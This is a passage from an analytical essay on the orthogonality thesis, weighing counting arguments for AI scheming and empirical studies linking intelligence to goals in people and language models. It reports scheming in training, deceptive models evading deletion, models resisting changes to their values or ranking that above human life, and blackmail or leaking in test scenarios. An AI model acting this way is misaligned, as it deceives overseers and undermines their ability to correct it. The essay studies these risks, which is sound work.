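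Arepo could not see how a statistical relationship could exist in such a space unless one imagines actual instances in it. Most people would agree that age and death are statistically related, despite "the huge space of all possible old people".

Byrnes then gave a more exact description, using all possible programs one megabyte long. A megabyte is 8,000,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 such programs. One could choose a test of intelligence, keep the programs that pass it, and ask what they are like. The full list is the kind of population the independence reading requires, because it is finite and every program can have the same weight. It therefore makes sense to ask whether intelligence predicts goals in this population, though nobody knows the answer. If some goals can share code with the minds that pursue them, as Taylor argued, intelligence and goals may not be independent even there.

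Arepo's practical point still holds, because nobody will build an AI by picking a megabyte of code at random. Similarly, an insurance company bases its prices on how long people actually live, not on how long they could possibly live. Another commenter defended equal weights as a common starting point in theoretical computer science. Someone replied that we already have plenty of information to move us away from that starting point. For instance, we know that programmers will want their systems to have certain motives, and that the programmers don't want to die.

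### What training selects

Developers make modern AI systems by training neural networks, gradually adjusting each network's internal settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a counting argument about this process that Carlsmith had discussed in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument is that almost any goal could lead an AI to scheme, whereas an AI that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

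Belrose and Pope respond with a parody about a network trained on only 992 problems to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every pair. Almost all the assignments that get those 992 problems right do badly on the rest, so counting would lead us to expect the network to memorize its examples and learn nothing about addition. Such networks do learn to solve new problems, and larger networks, which can represent even more bad assignments, usually do better than smaller ones.

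The bad networks are also possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and their settings were often close to those that ordinary training finds. There are plenty of these bad networks, but ordinary training doesn't produce them, which shows that something can be possible, and even common among the possibilities, without being likely.

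Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give each outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They say it works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. They conclude that we should put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That seems much too confident. Showing that an argument for scheming is bad removes a reason to expect schemers, but a figure as low as 0.1% needs strong evidence that training avoids them. The essay offers some evidence, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but discusses it only very briefly.

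Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so unless we have a reason to think training would avoid them, we should give the possibility substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reply that one could say the same about memorizing. But before anyone had tried large networks, it was reasonable to take memorizing seriously, and many experts did until evidence about training showed they were wrong.

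Probably the best reply to the parody came from a commenter on the essay, who drew on Hubinger to argue that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs or settings that produce each behavior, not the behaviors themselves. Suppose a network can hold any program of 20 bits, and a general rule for addition needs 5 of them. The other 15 bits can be anything, so 2¹⁵ programs, or 32,768, follow the rule. Suppose there are also 1,000 ways to memorize the examples and give nonsense answers elsewhere, each of which needs 18 bits. Each leaves 2 bits free, which allows 4 programs, or 4,000 in all. The general rule is only one of 1,001 possible behaviors, but about 89% of these programs follow it. If we count programs, the argument leads to the correct prediction that networks will learn to add.

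The commenter thought that the same kind of count still favours bad goals. If an AI understands that it is in training and can plan far enough ahead, almost any goal gives it a reason to produce the right answers for now. The training examples would then not separate good goals from bad ones. The commenter agreed that the argument is negligible if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

Another commenter asked what counting possible goals still contributes once they are weighted by simplicity, and cited a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In it, an AI learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of training rounds was enough to fix this, although a vast number of stranger goals would have fitted the new rounds equally well.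 The result is encouraging, but this AI was not capable of pretending to want the coin.

*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, claims that counting arguments have been at the core of Yudkowsky's case since 2008. The essay compares them with the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible proteins to have arisen by chance. Evolution keeps what works and builds on it, and AI developers likewise start from human data and existing systems. Gyges quotes a 2013 statement by Yudkowsky that a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we find worthwhile. That may well be true even if no one ever generates a goal at random.

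Stronger evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in 2025. According to the book, the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges argues that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces. That can't be right, since a house of cards is vanishingly unlikely to survive an earthquake, and we know this without counting the ways to arrange cards.

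*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another critical essay, instead takes the book's central thesis to be that methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very unlike ours. It says the book supports this with an analogy to evolution. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares have replaced the even draw with a claim about training, which is the right kind of claim to support a conclusion about likelihood. The essay objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. The words "no matter how it was trained" make that objection harder to answer, because they suggest that no result about a particular training method would change the conclusion.

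## How critics move between correlation and impossibility

A tendency for intelligence and good values to go together would count against the orthogonality thesis only if the thesis means that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Some critics argue for such a tendency and conclude that the thesis is false. Some defenders reason in the opposite direction, inferring what is likely from what is possible.

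### Whether learning makes people better

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard "education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". The word "practical" suggests that he is thinking of real people, and therefore of the independence reading. His remark does not count against the co-possibility reading, because schools could make nine in ten pupils kinder and leave the tenth both clever and cruel.

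The argument has a gap even as a case against independence. Education can improve what people do without changing what they want for its own sake. A doctor who learns about germs starts washing her hands because she already wanted her patients to live. Education might also make people kinder by the same amount whatever their intelligence, perhaps by teaching them to get along with strangers. It would then improve people morally even though intelligence did not predict kindness.

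*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay that starts from Aaronson's remark, drew some sharp replies on this. One reader thought that many failures to cooperate come from stupidity, not just evil, but had never realized that academics believed college made students more ethical, and called the idea "a hypothesis worth testing".

Another reader thought Aaronson had mistaken the thesis for a stronger claim. To this reader, the thesis is only that intelligence and goals need not be connected, and they probably are connected in GPT-4, which was trained on human writing. The reader added that anyone who wants such a connection has to design it into the system. That goes too far, because the thesis implies only that nobody can count on a connection. One could still arise as a side effect of the text that developers happen to use.

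The essay also quotes Aaronson, who admits that some Nazis held prestigious professorships but says they were mostly "mediocrities". He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. If he is right, talent and decent politics were correlated among German professors, but the two exceptions are enough to support the co-possibility reading.

Aaronson concedes as much about machines. He finds it strange that a paperclip maximizer would master moral philosophy to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." His position is reasonable, but it doesn't reject Bostrom's thesis. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Aaronson calls the thesis "one of the crucial underpinnings" of their case. Their case does need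 the thesis, but it also needs several other premises.

### Objective morality

The essay's own argument, a version of the motivating belief objection, does attack the co-possibility reading. The author thinks there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, and that a machine ten million times smarter than von Neumann would discover them and give up paperclips. The author argues that the machine would have to know calculus, and that no bachelor can be married, to take over the world, and that an agent that can work out facts like these should be able to work out moral facts too. If this is right, no machine could stay superintelligent and keep a worthless final goal, which would rule out a huge class of pairings of intelligence and goals.

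The author's main example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. A fully rational person, the author says, would see that the day of the week makes no difference. One reader objected that the man already knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label and that the pain will be just as bad. Parfit's example shows, at most, that a preference can be irrational even if the person who has it is missing no information. The author can't simply assume that a very intelligent machine would also be rational in this richer sense, because that is what the essay set out to prove.

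A second reader accepted that there are objective moral facts but thought intelligence might not lead to them. This reader compared possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many dense clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. On this view, reasoning moves a thinker towards a cluster, but nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others, so thinkers never reach it from most starting points. The author replied that thinkers can grasp new truths by reasoning, as well as tidy up old beliefs. Their main disagreement is whether reasoning can reveal new truths, and the essay doesn't settle it.

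The author puts the chance that moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) is true at 85%. If it is false, the author sees a 50% chance that we should act as if it were true anyway, because otherwise nothing matters. Multiplying 15% by 50% gives 7.5%, so the author concludes that realism has a 92.5% chance of being true. This is a mistake, because a reason to act as if something were true doesn't make it more likely to be true.

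The author weakens the claim in the comments. A reader suggested that the real issue was probability, not possibility, since we can imagine a being that is brilliant in general and wrong about any one thing. The author agreed, and said the claim was that intelligent machines would plausibly be moral "by default". If that means most of them would be moral, it does not contradict co-possibility, and it contradicts independence only if less intelligent machines are less often moral.

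The author gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true. The author's position would be more consistent if this means there are even odds that no superintelligence can have a worthless goal, rather than that half of all superintelligences will have good goals.

Even if the argument succeeds, we may not be safe. The author doubts that rationality clearly requires caring about other people, so a superintelligence might seek only its own pleasure. The author thinks that outcome might still be better than the world as it is, and adds that if killing us were objectively good, we should not try to prevent it.

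### Which goals survive competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* begins by conceding the co-possibility reading, which it calls logical orthogonality. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist somewhere among all possible minds. The post rejects only what it calls empirical orthogonality, the claim that after realistic training, competition and self-modification, "arbitrary dumb goals remain the plausible endgame".

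The argument starts from the difficulty of keeping a narrow goal. A paperclip maximizer that learns more physics has to keep translating its goal into new concepts, as Taylor also pointed out. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to that goal. A rival that values intelligence for its own sake has neither problem, so the author expects it to win in the end.

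The author adds that natural selection tends to turn means into ends, and that intelligence is the most general means because it helps in every environment, while a claw helps in only one. The urges that once helped our ancestors find food, mates and new valleys now also lead us to develop category theory and build space rockets.

How much an agent is held back by using resources to protect its goal depends on how much it uses and how long the competition lasts. Suppose one agent's resources grow by 2% a year and a paperclip maximizer's grow by only 1.9%, because it uses the difference to protect its goal. If they start equal, the first agent will have about 2.7 times the maximizer's resources after 1,000 years. If the maximizer starts with ten times as much, it will stay ahead for more than 2,300 years, which gives it plenty of time to eliminate the other agent.

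The author admits that the strongest objection is that a machine with a narrow goal might have to win only once, after which it could prevent further competition. The author replies that staying in control would itself take great intelligence, because the machine would have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for new threats. In the comments, the author adds that the Roman and British empires did not escape competitive pressure either. But even if staying in control requires great intelligence, a paperclip maximizer could do it for the sake of paperclips, without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

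Empirical orthogonality and the independence reading can each be true without the other. If competition left narrow goals in only 1% of agents at every level of intelligence, empirical orthogonality would be false, even though an agent's intelligence would not help predict whether its goal was narrow. If 90% of the less intelligent agents and 50% of the most intelligent had narrow goals, independence would be false, but a superintelligence with a narrow goal would still be plausible.

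The post's one claim about correlation is that intelligence and goals are correlated if agents express their goals in terms of their picture of the world and intelligence changes that picture. This doesn't follow, because greater intelligence might change goals in random directions, and the mix of goals could then be the same at every level of intelligence.

Several readers doubted that anyone believed what the post attacks. One quoted Arbital's statement that the thesis is about the design of possible agents, and said it was "trivially false" that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. This reader thought that even Arbital's strong version is about minds designed from scratch by someone with a deep understanding of intelligence, not minds grown by trial and error. Another reader said that the difficulty of keeping a goal stable was the core of the usual case that alignment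 is hard, but agreed that there is a significant risk of a superintelligence with a valueless goal. So the post does have opponents, though saying there is a significant risk of such a superintelligence is weaker than saying we should expect one.

Another reader noticed that the author's wording shifts. The post denies that a superintelligence "should be expected" to keep a narrow goal, but a note added later is about whether one "can". The reader asked, "Well, which one is it?" This was a good question, because denying that a superintelligence can keep a narrow goal would contradict the author's opening concession.

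The author also finds it contradictory that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A reader replied that the machine would notice and not care, just as people still care about the many values they know evolution gave them. Someone else pointed out that physics students rarely change their taste in art after learning quantum mechanics, but another reader answered that losing belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal.

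To the author's credit, the post lists five findings that would count against it:

- increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their training targets while their understanding of the world changes;
- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with;
- agents that seek intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments;
- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in machines;
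- a single dominant machine locks in a narrow goal before competition can change it.

The third is probably the easiest to test, because researchers could set up such contests in simulated worlds. The first sets too high a standard, because a model that drifted from paperclips to staples would not have preserved its target perfectly but would be no closer to valuing intelligence. To test independence, researchers would have to compare the mix of goals at different levels of intelligence, and none of the five quite does that.

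### Rewards that help an agent learn

Taylor, who defends the obliqueness thesis, gives a simpler example, in which developers train an agent to beat the video game Minecraft. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. They could reward the agent only for beating the game, but in practice this fails, presumably because a beginner almost never gets far enough to earn anything. An agent rewarded for exploring and gathering resources is much more likely to win, even though it isn't rewarded for winning.

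Suppose developers trained 100 agents with each reward, and 60 of the explorers but only two of the others learned to beat the game. Explorers would make up about 97% of the agents that could beat the game and 29% of those that couldn't. An agent's ability would therefore be an excellent clue to its reward.

Taylor concludes that orthogonality holds for almost no architectures, meaning general ways of building agents. She allows that it may hold for some architecture, and she thinks this is the best way to defend the thesis. Her point is evidence against independence among the agents that people actually build, but not against co-possibility. One complication is that an agent's final goal may not match the reward its trainers used. Her example also favours agents that like gathering resources, which gives little reason to expect kindness.

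### Values learned from text

Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies his argument about living things to large language models. They learn by predicting human writing, and most writers express views that their readers find morally acceptable. A model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "wrong". If asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it would never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

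If he is right about what the models do, he has found a high base rate of decent values among them. Weak and strong models might learn the same values from the same text, so this doesn't show that intelligence and values are dependent. He also reports that models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. This could be a sign of dependence, but a machine can be good at moral reasoning without caring about morality.

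Heylighen then claims that it is impossible for a machine with one rigid goal to become very intelligent. If a chatbot has 10,000 words to choose from, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, so no machine could check them all against its goal. An intelligent agent therefore needs some sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks this sense comes from a rich set of values, which a machine with one rigid goal would lack.

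Heylighen's own example of chess suggests a reply. He estimates that a game has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences of moves. Chess programs can't check them all, yet they beat every human player, and the shortcuts they use to pick which moves to consider include no concern for people. His argument shows that an intelligent agent needs good shortcuts, but not that they must be humane, or that a paperclip maximizer couldn't learn ones that help it make paperclips.

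### Independence as a reason not to worry

Some people who play down the danger of AI also use something close to the independence reading. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Turing Post's summary, *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*, quotes their claim that intelligence does not provide the goal, "merely the means to achieve it". Bostrom would agree with that claim, but he treats it as a warning.

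LeCun has also made the point statistically. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he told the journalist Billy Perrigo, "The desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence at all." According to Business Insider, he told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful. The Decoder reports a similar argument, that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

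These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee power, but a few exceptions can't show that the two are uncorrelated. The examples are also about who has power, which is different from who wants it.

Even if LeCun is right that the desire to dominate does not correlate with intelligence, that alone is not reassuring. The desire would be independent of intelligence whether 0.1% or 60% of AI systems at every level had it. The desire must also be rare. LeCun's reassurance depends mostly on his reasons for expecting this, which are that AI did not evolve and that people will set its goals. Whether those reasons are good enough depends partly on how many systems there are. If companies ran 10,000 systems and one in 1,000 wanted to dominate, about ten would want to, and it would matter a great deal how intelligent those ten were.

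If the desire is independent of intelligence and rare among today's systems, then, other things being equal, it should also be rare among more intelligent ones.

Perrigo objected that the people with an urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. If so, a desire can have far more influence than you would expect from how few people have it. LeCun answered that evolution gave humans this drive because they live in hierarchical groups, whereas orangutans are not social and have no use for it. Perrigo replied that this is why humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species.

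An agent may also seek power without any desire to dominate, because power is useful for achieving many other goals (instrumental convergence). *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from this only that we should not be extremely confident, before releasing an agent, that it won't seek power.

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis but reaches the same comforting conclusion as LeCun. He argues that developers and users select AI systems for being useful, which favours systems that flatter people over ones that compete with them. This is again a claim about the base rate. But he also imagines a chatbot that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can train systems not to do this, but his example illustrates well how a machine could gain power over someone merely to be helpful.

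A comment on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests a third kind of reassurance, based on statistical dependence. The commenter says the usual argument that AI will be catastrophic would fail if human-friendly values were strongly enough correlated with performance. This might happen if AI improved slowly and people deleted every system that tried to misbehave. The commenter adds that the systems must not be deceptive. Otherwise, deleting those that got caught might favour those better at hiding.

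### Goals that change and bodies that favour them

A few critics claim that some pairings are impossible. The discussion of the LessWrong post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* includes the claim that the thesis is "stone-dead" because some goals do not fit into an overly simple model of the world. This is much the same as Cannon's point about simple minds, and it doesn't limit what a superintelligence could want.

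*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, is about machines that choose to change their goals. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Suppose an AGI wants paperclips and promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Her help would produce ten paperclips, and the reward would use up three. Once she has helped, the machine gains nothing by giving her the reward, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. But if the machine visibly rewrote its utility function so that it hated breaking promises, she would help, and it would end up with seven more paperclips.

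This works only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goals, and the authors say that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. A machine with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. In the harshest environment, many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources without coordinating, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each has to keep giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more convincing enemy, until almost none of it is left. The survivors might all have nearly the same utility function.

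A paperclip maximizer could not last in that environment but could in others. The argument therefore refutes only the authors' strong version of the thesis, and the co-possibility reading requires only the weak version.

The authors count these cases against the orthogonality thesis, rather than as exceptions to the rule that agents protect their goals, because in most of them the machine's decision to change its goals depends on how intelligent it is. That is a reason to expect a statistical connection between intelligence and goals, so it works better as an objection to the independence reading of the thesis. Intelligence might well help to predict goals among machines with a few rivals. It might not in the harshest environment, because if every survivor wants the same thing, goals don't vary with intelligence.

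*Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (Bennett, 2025) takes the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, and offers a proof that this is false. Bennett's example is AIXI, the idealized agent that Armstrong used. AIXI's performance depends on the choice of an abstract computer that interprets everything it does, and a bad choice can make it perform arbitrarily badly. Bennett regards this computer as a kind of body, and he argues that every body favours some goals over others. Since intelligence also depends on the body, he concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent.

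Those two links are not enough to show that intelligence and goals are statistically dependent. Suppose half of 100 robots have large computers, which make them more intelligent, and half have small ones. In each half, 25 robots have arms and want to stack boxes, and 25 have wheels and want to deliver parcels. A robot's body determines both its intelligence and its goal, yet intelligence does not predict goals, because half the robots at each level of intelligence want to stack boxes. A proof against statistical independence would have to rule out populations like this one.

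Bennett's argument does more damage to the idea that intelligence would serve any goal equally well in any body than to the co-possibility reading, which doesn't require that idea. Bennett writes that "every policy can be optimal if we choose the right body", which suggests that someone building a machine to pursue an odd goal would have to choose its body carefully, not that the machine is impossible.

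## What people and AI models show about intelligence and goals

To test whether intelligence and goals are independent, researchers need a population, a measure of intelligence and a measure of goals. Most AI studies measure intelligence with MMLU, a general knowledge exam, or GPQA, a difficult science exam. Neither tests planning very directly, so they only partly match Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Goals are harder to measure, because a good measure must not change merely because an agent is more competent.

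An ethics exam is a poor measure of a student's goals, since a clever student who cared about nobody could still get top marks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar problem with R-Judge, a test in which an AI model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which were unsafe. When 20 models were ranked by accuracy on R-Judge and by score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Recognizing danger takes knowledge, so accuracy on R-Judge reveals little about which models would choose to avoid it. When Wang and colleagues counted only how often a model correctly called a harmless record harmless, the correlation with MMLU fell to 0.16.

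Competence can also make an agent look less safe. AgentHarm, another test in the same study, gives AI agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each one they complete. If two models always agree to help a criminal, but one completes 80% of the work and the other 20%, the weaker model will seem much safer even though it is just as willing to help.

Training that damages a model's abilities can seem to change its goals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model may give more answers that count as misaligned because it has become worse at remembering facts or resisting a misleading user. In its experiments, larger losses of ability tended to go with larger increases in bad behaviour, but the correlations were weak, between −0.04 and −0.27. Lost ability alone did not explain the results, because models trained on bad examples changed more than models given comparable training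 without them.

### People

*An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) compared the cognitive ability of 1.2 million people in Swedish registers with whether they gave to charity, voted and had eco-friendly cars. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 40% more likely to give, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own such a car, according to Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025). One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people. If 10 in 100 people of average intelligence gave to charity, about 14 in 100 people who scored one standard deviation higher would give.

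PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* gives these figures for men. The pattern was much the same for women who had taken the military's tests, except that the result for cars was not statistically significant. The associations remained when Elinder and Erixson compared twins with each other, which removes much of the influence of family background.

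So intelligence does help predict these kinds of behaviour among Swedes. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* suggests several explanations for the link between intelligence and helping others. Generosity makes people seem trustworthy, and intelligent people may be better at seeing the long-term benefits of a good reputation. They may also have more money, so giving costs them relatively little, and they may be better at noticing what others need. All of these explanations could be true even if intelligent people don't care more about others for their own sake. Comparing twins doesn't rule them out, because the more intelligent twin may also be richer.

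Asking people what they value is a more direct approach. Anglim and Marty (2024), in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, gave 15,552 Australian adults intelligence tests and a standard questionnaire about values. PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports that people who did worse on abstract reasoning cared more about security and tradition, but that all the links between intelligence and values were weak. The participants were applying for jobs, so they had a reason to give answers an employer would like, and the more intelligent ones may have been better at guessing those answers.

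Studies of personality also find only weak links. *Personality and intelligence*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covers 162,636 people. Of the five broad traits psychologists most often use, openness to experience had the strongest correlation with intelligence, at 0.20, followed by neuroticism at −0.09. Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, must therefore have had an even weaker correlation.

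The strength of such connections also varies between groups of people. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) pooled 571 results on neuroticism and intelligence from 403,087 people. They estimated that the correlation averages −0.08 and that 80% of the underlying correlations fall between −0.20 and 0.04. The connection may therefore disappear or reverse in some populations.

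Psychopathy is perhaps the most interesting case because it includes a lack of concern for others. Hervey Cleckley, who developed the first formal criteria for it, thought psychopaths were usually cleverer than average. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes this history and reports that later researchers found little reason to agree with him.

In a 2018 meta-analysis, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell pooled 105 correlations from 27,094 people and found a slight negative correlation (−0.07) between intelligence and psychopathy. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 48% of people with above-average intelligence would have above-average psychopathy scores, compared with 52% of everyone else. You would learn almost nothing from an intelligence test about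 whether someone was a psychopath. Intelligence had slightly stronger correlations with antisocial personality disorder (−0.13) and conduct disorder (−0.11).

It is also unclear how well these diagnoses measure goals. An impulsive person may behave badly without wanting to, and a clever manipulator may go undetected. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of psychopathy and two related traits, mentions the argument that people with these traits need a certain level of intelligence to exploit others effectively. If so, unintelligent people with the same callous aims might look less dangerous than they are.

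The evidence from people therefore counts against exact independence, at least for behaviour, and suggests a slight tendency for more intelligent people to behave more decently. But it doesn't show whether intelligence makes people's final goals better.

### What AI models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times and with the options in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x), which is a measure of how much the model likes it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. Their formula for the chance that a model chooses x over y is

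P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))].

The function Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average utility of 1, and both variances are 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. These models were also less likely to have circular preferences, like those in the earlier example of tea, coffee and water. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a circle. This fits Taylor's argument that intelligence tends to remove inconsistent preferences.

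Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. If these stated preferences are goals, intelligence and goals are not independent among the 23 models. But the researchers suspect the preferences converged because developers trained the models on overlapping data. Equally intelligent models trained on other data might have quite different preferences.

Some of the convergence could also come from weaker models giving more random answers. If two models have the same underlying preferences but random noise accounts for half the variation in each model's utility scores, the scores will have a correlation of only about 0.5. If noise accounts for a tenth, the correlation will be about 0.9. The preferences would then seem to converge as the models improved, even though they had been identical all along. Asking each question many times reduces this problem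 but may not eliminate it.

The more capable models had better preferences in some areas but not in others. They were more strongly opposed to AIs gaining power by force, which is reassuring. But they were also more opposed to changes in their own values, which is a concern because developers may need to correct them. Their liking for peaceful kinds of power showed no clear trend with capability.

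Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences stay the same when the task changes. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either without a task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order of the outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied much more. For a typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest.

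Some of the changes involved the preferences that worry people. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a human death for six of the seven world regions in the study. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions. Of the five models, Claude was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but a more capable model clearly does not always have more stable preferences across tasks.

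It is also uncertain whether stated preferences guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that, in open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome they had rated highest more than 60% of the time, but these were still only answers to questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models and could predict about 94% of their choices between outcomes from their other choices, yet its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap". *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes how Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder, with no reliable effect. If a person claimed to love money but worked no harder when offered more of it, we would start to doubt the claim.

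*AI Revealed Preferences* also cites a finding that different models state almost the same values but often don't act in line with them. Some of the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found may therefore be in what models say about values.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that fails may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing any goal very consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these possibilities by giving models the same tasks many times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

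error = bias² + variance.

Error can come from bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, or from variance, the tendency to make different ones. One measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose a small model has a total error of 10, with 8 from bias and 2 from variance. Its incoherence is 20%. A larger model might have a total error of 2, with 1 from each, so its incoherence would be 50%. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, even though its answers vary less.

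Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' mistakes were less incoherent on easy questions, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, but a larger share of their remaining error came from variance. They seemed to learn the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

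This finding doesn't necessarily contradict *Utility Engineering*, in which larger models were more coherent. *Utility Engineering* measured whether a model's stated preferences fit together, while the other study measured what share of a model's mistakes was random. People can have a very stable ranking of careers and still make erratic mistakes at work.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. That is a broad conclusion to draw from exams, coding tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. They acknowledge that they did not test badly specified training goals in any meaningful way, and they worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. Their results still raise a problem for testing independence, because if a model's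 behaviour fits no goal very well, researchers may not be able to say which final goal to record for it.

### Measures of bad behaviour

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared many AI safety tests with measures of general ability and found that a lot of the tests correlated highly with ability. The paper warned that developers could present an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. Readers could just as easily misread such a correlation as evidence that intelligence makes AI good.

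Wang and colleagues looked at more recent models and found that the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse on one test. The test puts models in fictional situations where they can blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one of these things in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini did so in 1%. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44.

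But when the researchers added 19 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07. This change could itself be due to chance, because its margin of error includes zero. We therefore can't tell from the study whether, or in which direction, intelligence predicted this kind of behaviour.

Small samples can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two of their safety measures, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

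*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the most capable models and one of the most prone to unsafe choices. Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much safer than most. *PropensityBench* describes ability as "largely decoupled" from safety. That is a fair description of the straight-line relation, but two things can have a low correlation without being independent, as in Table C.

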